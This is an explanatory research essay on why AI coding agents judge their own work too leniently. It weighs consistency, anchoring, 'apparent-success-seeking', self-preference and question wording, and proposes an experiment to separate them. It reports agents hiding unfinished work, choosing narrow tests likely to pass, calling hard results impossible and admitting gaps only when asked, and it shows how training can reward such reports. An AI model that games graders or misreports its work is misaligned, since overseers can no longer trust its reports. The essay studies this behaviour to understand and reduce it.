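Greenblatt attributes the gap to reinforcement learning, which happens before the session. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The problem arises when the grader can't check everything.

In an invented example, a complete job scores 10 points and a job with an admitted gap scores 6. A job with a hidden gap scores 10 if the grader misses the gap and 2 if the grader finds it. If the grader finds 20% of hidden gaps, hiding one scores an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points, compared with 6 for admitting it, so training favours reports that look finished. Admitting the gap scores higher only if the grader finds more than half of hidden gaps.

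Greenblatt calls the result "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects it comes from a mix of habits that happened to score well, combined with motivated reasoning, rather than from a single, deliberate aim of looking successful. He isn't sure that better grading of the current training tasks would remove all of it.

Several other habits Greenblatt describes would fit this account. His agents were reluctant to run a program from end to end, and preferred narrow tests that were likely to pass. They almost never said they were unsure whether they had done a good job. When they reported a failure, they tended to blame something outside their control or call a difficult result impossible. Greenblatt is less confident about the reluctance to find flaws than about the rest, and thinks poor engineering judgment explains part of it.

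The distinctive prediction of Greenblatt's view is that leniency should increase with the difficulty of checking the work. His agents did mostly skip parts whose completion was hard to verify. But those parts were often also the hardest to do, so limited ability would produce much the same pattern. The admissions are better evidence for his view, because they suggest the model had the information and left it out of its report.

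This explanation is hard to separate from consistency because both could produce a turn-placement effect. During training, the work that earns the reward is normally in the model's own turn, so a habit of presenting it favourably might appear only there. But if ordinary consistency is the cause, the effect should already exist before reinforcement learning, whereas Greenblatt's hypothesis implies that it should grow during training on work that graders can't check well.

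In the self-correction experiments described earlier, models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot for errors in their own turn. This counts against the idea that all reinforcement learning makes models overlook their mistakes, but it is compatible with Greenblatt's narrower claim. A grader can easily check the answer to a maths problem, so a model that catches its own errors will score better.

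OpenAI's December 2025 work on "confessions" partly tests this explanation. It rewards an honest report separately from the task, so a model that does badly on the task can still earn a reward for saying so. In the invented example, the model would no longer lose four points for admitting the gap in this separate report. If models leave gaps out of ordinary reports because they are rewarded for looking finished, they should admit more of them in their confessions.

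An honest confession would also show that the model could report the gap with its whole history still in the context window. But it couldn't show where the original dishonesty came from, because a new reward can correct a habit whatever caused it. A confession also differs from a review, because a model can report every fault it knows about and still miss those it would have found by running the program. Khullar and colleagues group confessions with methods in which a model judges work that the conversation implicitly attributes to it, the condition under which they found self-attribution bias.

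The same kind of training might affect fresh reviewers. If a grader can't easily tell real faults from invented ones, a long list of findings may look like a successful review. That would help explain why fresh reviewers report faults in sound code, but no study has traced those false alarms to training.

### A preference for familiar text

Models may also be lenient because their own code is the kind they would expect to see. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and it is usually low for text the model wrote itself. If the model treats familiarity as a sign of quality, it will overrate its own patches. A patch is just as familiar in a new session, so a fresh session of the same model should be as lenient as the old one, and only a different model should help.

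The early evidence came from news summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare their own summaries with those of other models and people, and the models favoured their own. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90%. Models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly.

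When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels saying who had written each summary, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own in one set of articles, but the labels made no clear difference in the other. The first result is a stronger response to stated authorship than Khullar and colleagues found for code. However, the studies used different formats, and a model choosing between two labelled texts can use the label to break a near tie.

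Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' judgments of chatbot answers with people's choices between the same answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. They measured bias as the difference between these two rates, and GPT-4's, at 0.52, was the highest of the eight models tested.

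Looking for the cause, Wataoka and colleagues found that four of six open models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, about equally whether or not the model had written the answer. This suggests that familiarity matters more than authorship. But the researchers couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias.

A good model may also be right to prefer its own work. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using maths problems, factual questions and short programs whose correctness they could check. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but mostly because those answers were correct. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was correct, the largest Qwen and Llama models were right over 95% of the time when they chose their own.

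The preference became harmful when the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. In those cases, the largest Qwen model still chose its own answer 86% of the time in maths and 73% on factual questions. For code, large models did so roughly 50% to 75% of the time. Models made this mistake less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

These figures may not show favouritism, because a model that gets a problem wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies, including those on news summaries and on verifiable answers, but replaced the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge preferred that answer just as often, favouritism towards its own work couldn't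 be the reason.

The table shows some of their results for short programs. The first figure is the average probability that the judge votes for its own wrong program over a correct one. The second is how much higher that probability is than when another model wrote the wrong program.

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong program | Excess over another model's wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
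| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7% | 9.0 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 0.5 points |

By these figures, about 15.5 of the 25.8 points for Qwen2.5-72B reflect difficulty in judging the problem. Each row covers only 45 to 65 problems, and the excess in the last row is not statistically significant. Across all their tests, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference to poor judgment of difficult questions, leaving 10.4% as possible favouritism.

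For the news summaries, the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior. The benefit of reasoning also became inconsistent under the new control, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more when they reasoned first.

Self-preference therefore seems to exist in some models, especially larger ones, but it is much weaker than the early studies suggested. It can't explain the turn-placement effect, because the patch was equally familiar in both positions. Khullar and colleagues also found little sign of favouritism in a fresh context, where self-preference should appear if it were the cause.

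Comparisons with other models support the same conclusion. In Song's study of planted errors, fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 on code, 40.7%, although Opus had written the code. Other companies' models did better on documents, with an F1 of up to 42.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored lower overall than Opus did in self-review. If familiarity were the main obstacle, even a weaker model from another company should have had some advantage, but differences in ability could easily have hidden a small one.

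In most of this research, a model chooses between two short texts, whereas a code reviewer usually judges one patch. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), another study of self-preference, lists agent tasks among the areas that still need investigation.

### The role and the question

The last explanation is that a request indicates what a satisfactory answer would look like, which could explain the gap even if the model had no bias towards its own work. "Did you miss anything?" allows a simple no, but "return only actionable findings" makes an empty list look like a failure, so the reviewer searches for longer and reports weaker suspicions. Telling an agent to act as a critic can have the same effect, because it can only do that job if it finds something to criticise.

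A second review can also find more errors when the model and the kind of context stay the same, because a model's output varies from run to run and two reviews will cover somewhat different things. In Song's study, two fresh Opus reviews together found considerably more of the planted errors than one did on average. A developer who asks for a self-review and then a fresh review is comparing one attempt with two, so another self-review might also have found some of what the fresh session adds.

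If differences in the question and the number of attempts explain the whole gap, it should disappear when both sessions get the same question and the same number of attempts. A more pointed question should also help the old session as much as the new one. There is good evidence that the question matters. Some agents named a fault only when asked about faults, and fresh reviewers gave lower estimates when told to look for bugs.

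A request can redirect a reviewer without improving it. Song's second self-review concentrated on parts the first hadn't mentioned. It found 16% of the errors about the intended environment, compared with 13% for fresh review, but 12% of the gaps in recovering from failures, compared with 19%. Song suggests that the second pass moved attention from one kind of error to another.

The wording of the question can't explain the results on authorship, however. Khullar and colleagues tried several versions of the fresh-context prompt, including some that told the model to judge "objectively" or "fairly", and the ratings barely changed. They also argue that if the fresh prompt had only sounded harsher, the gap should have been just as large for patches by other models, but in many of those cases it nearly vanished.

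Users seldom ask both sessions the same question, so much of the difference they notice may still come from the question. If so, part of the gap is in how harsh the reviews are, rather than how accurate they are.

### Five explanations against six findings

The table takes each explanation alone. "Open" means that the explanation could accommodate the finding but doesn't clearly predict it.

| Finding | Consistency | Anchoring | Apparent success | Self-preference | Question |
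|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings rise when a patch is in the model's own turn, mostly if the model wrote it | Partly expected | Not expected | Open | Not expected | Not expected |
| An essay judge gives higher scores when it sees the conversation | Expected | Expected | Open | Not expected | Not expected |
| Workers' write-ups mislead fresh reviewers | Not expected | Expected | Partly expected | Open | Open |
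| Agents skip work that is hard to check, then admit it when asked | Not expected | Not expected | Expected | Not expected | Partly expected |
| Models show little favouritism towards their own code in a fresh session | Expected | Expected | Open | Not expected | Expected |
| A more specific question exposes more faults in the same session | Open | Open | Open | Open | Expected |

No explanation accounts for every finding. Self-preference is the weakest explanation for the gap between sessions. Consistency best fits the controlled ratings, and apparent success best fits the reports of unfinished work, although the evidence for apparent success comes mostly from one user's experience.

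### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could start with finished sessions in which two different models had worked on the same software tasks. Hidden tests would identify working and failing patches, and the researchers would select equal numbers of each. They would then have every patch reviewed under all 16 combinations of four choices:

- History: the reviewer gets the agent's reasoning and earlier attempts, or only the request and the patch.
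- Turn placement: this material appears in the reviewer's own earlier turns, or inside a user message.
- Model: the reviewer is the model that wrote the patch, or the other one.
- Question: the user asks whether the patch is ready to merge, or asks for a list of faults first. Both versions end with the same yes-or-no decision.

Both models would write patches and review their own and each other's, to separate a model's general strictness from any extra strictness toward another model's work. The request would be the same in every condition, and each review would run in a separate copy of the session.

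If consistency explains the gap, reviewers should approve more failing patches when the patch is in their own turn, even without the reasoning. Anchoring predicts more approvals whenever the reasoning is present, even when it is in a user message and the other model is reviewing. Self-preference predicts that each model will be more lenient towards its own patches, even when they are in a user message without the history. If the review question explains the gap, asking for faults should reduce approvals in every condition. If turn placement affects approvals only when a model reviews its own patch, that would suggest the model recognises its work.

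The approval rates for working and failing patches would give the threshold and d′ in each condition. With 200 failing patches, the standard error of the difference between approval rates of 35% and 20% would be about 4.4 points, even if the analysis ignored that both conditions use the same patches. That is small enough to detect a 15-point gap.

Testing the apparent-success explanation requires one more comparison, because changing the prompt cannot undo a model's training. A developer could run the experiment on versions of one model saved before, during and after reinforcement learning, and sort the tasks by how easily a grader could check them. If Greenblatt's hypothesis is right, the model's leniency towards its own work will grow during this training, mainly on tasks that are hard to check. If the leniency is just as strong before training, consistency is the better explanation.
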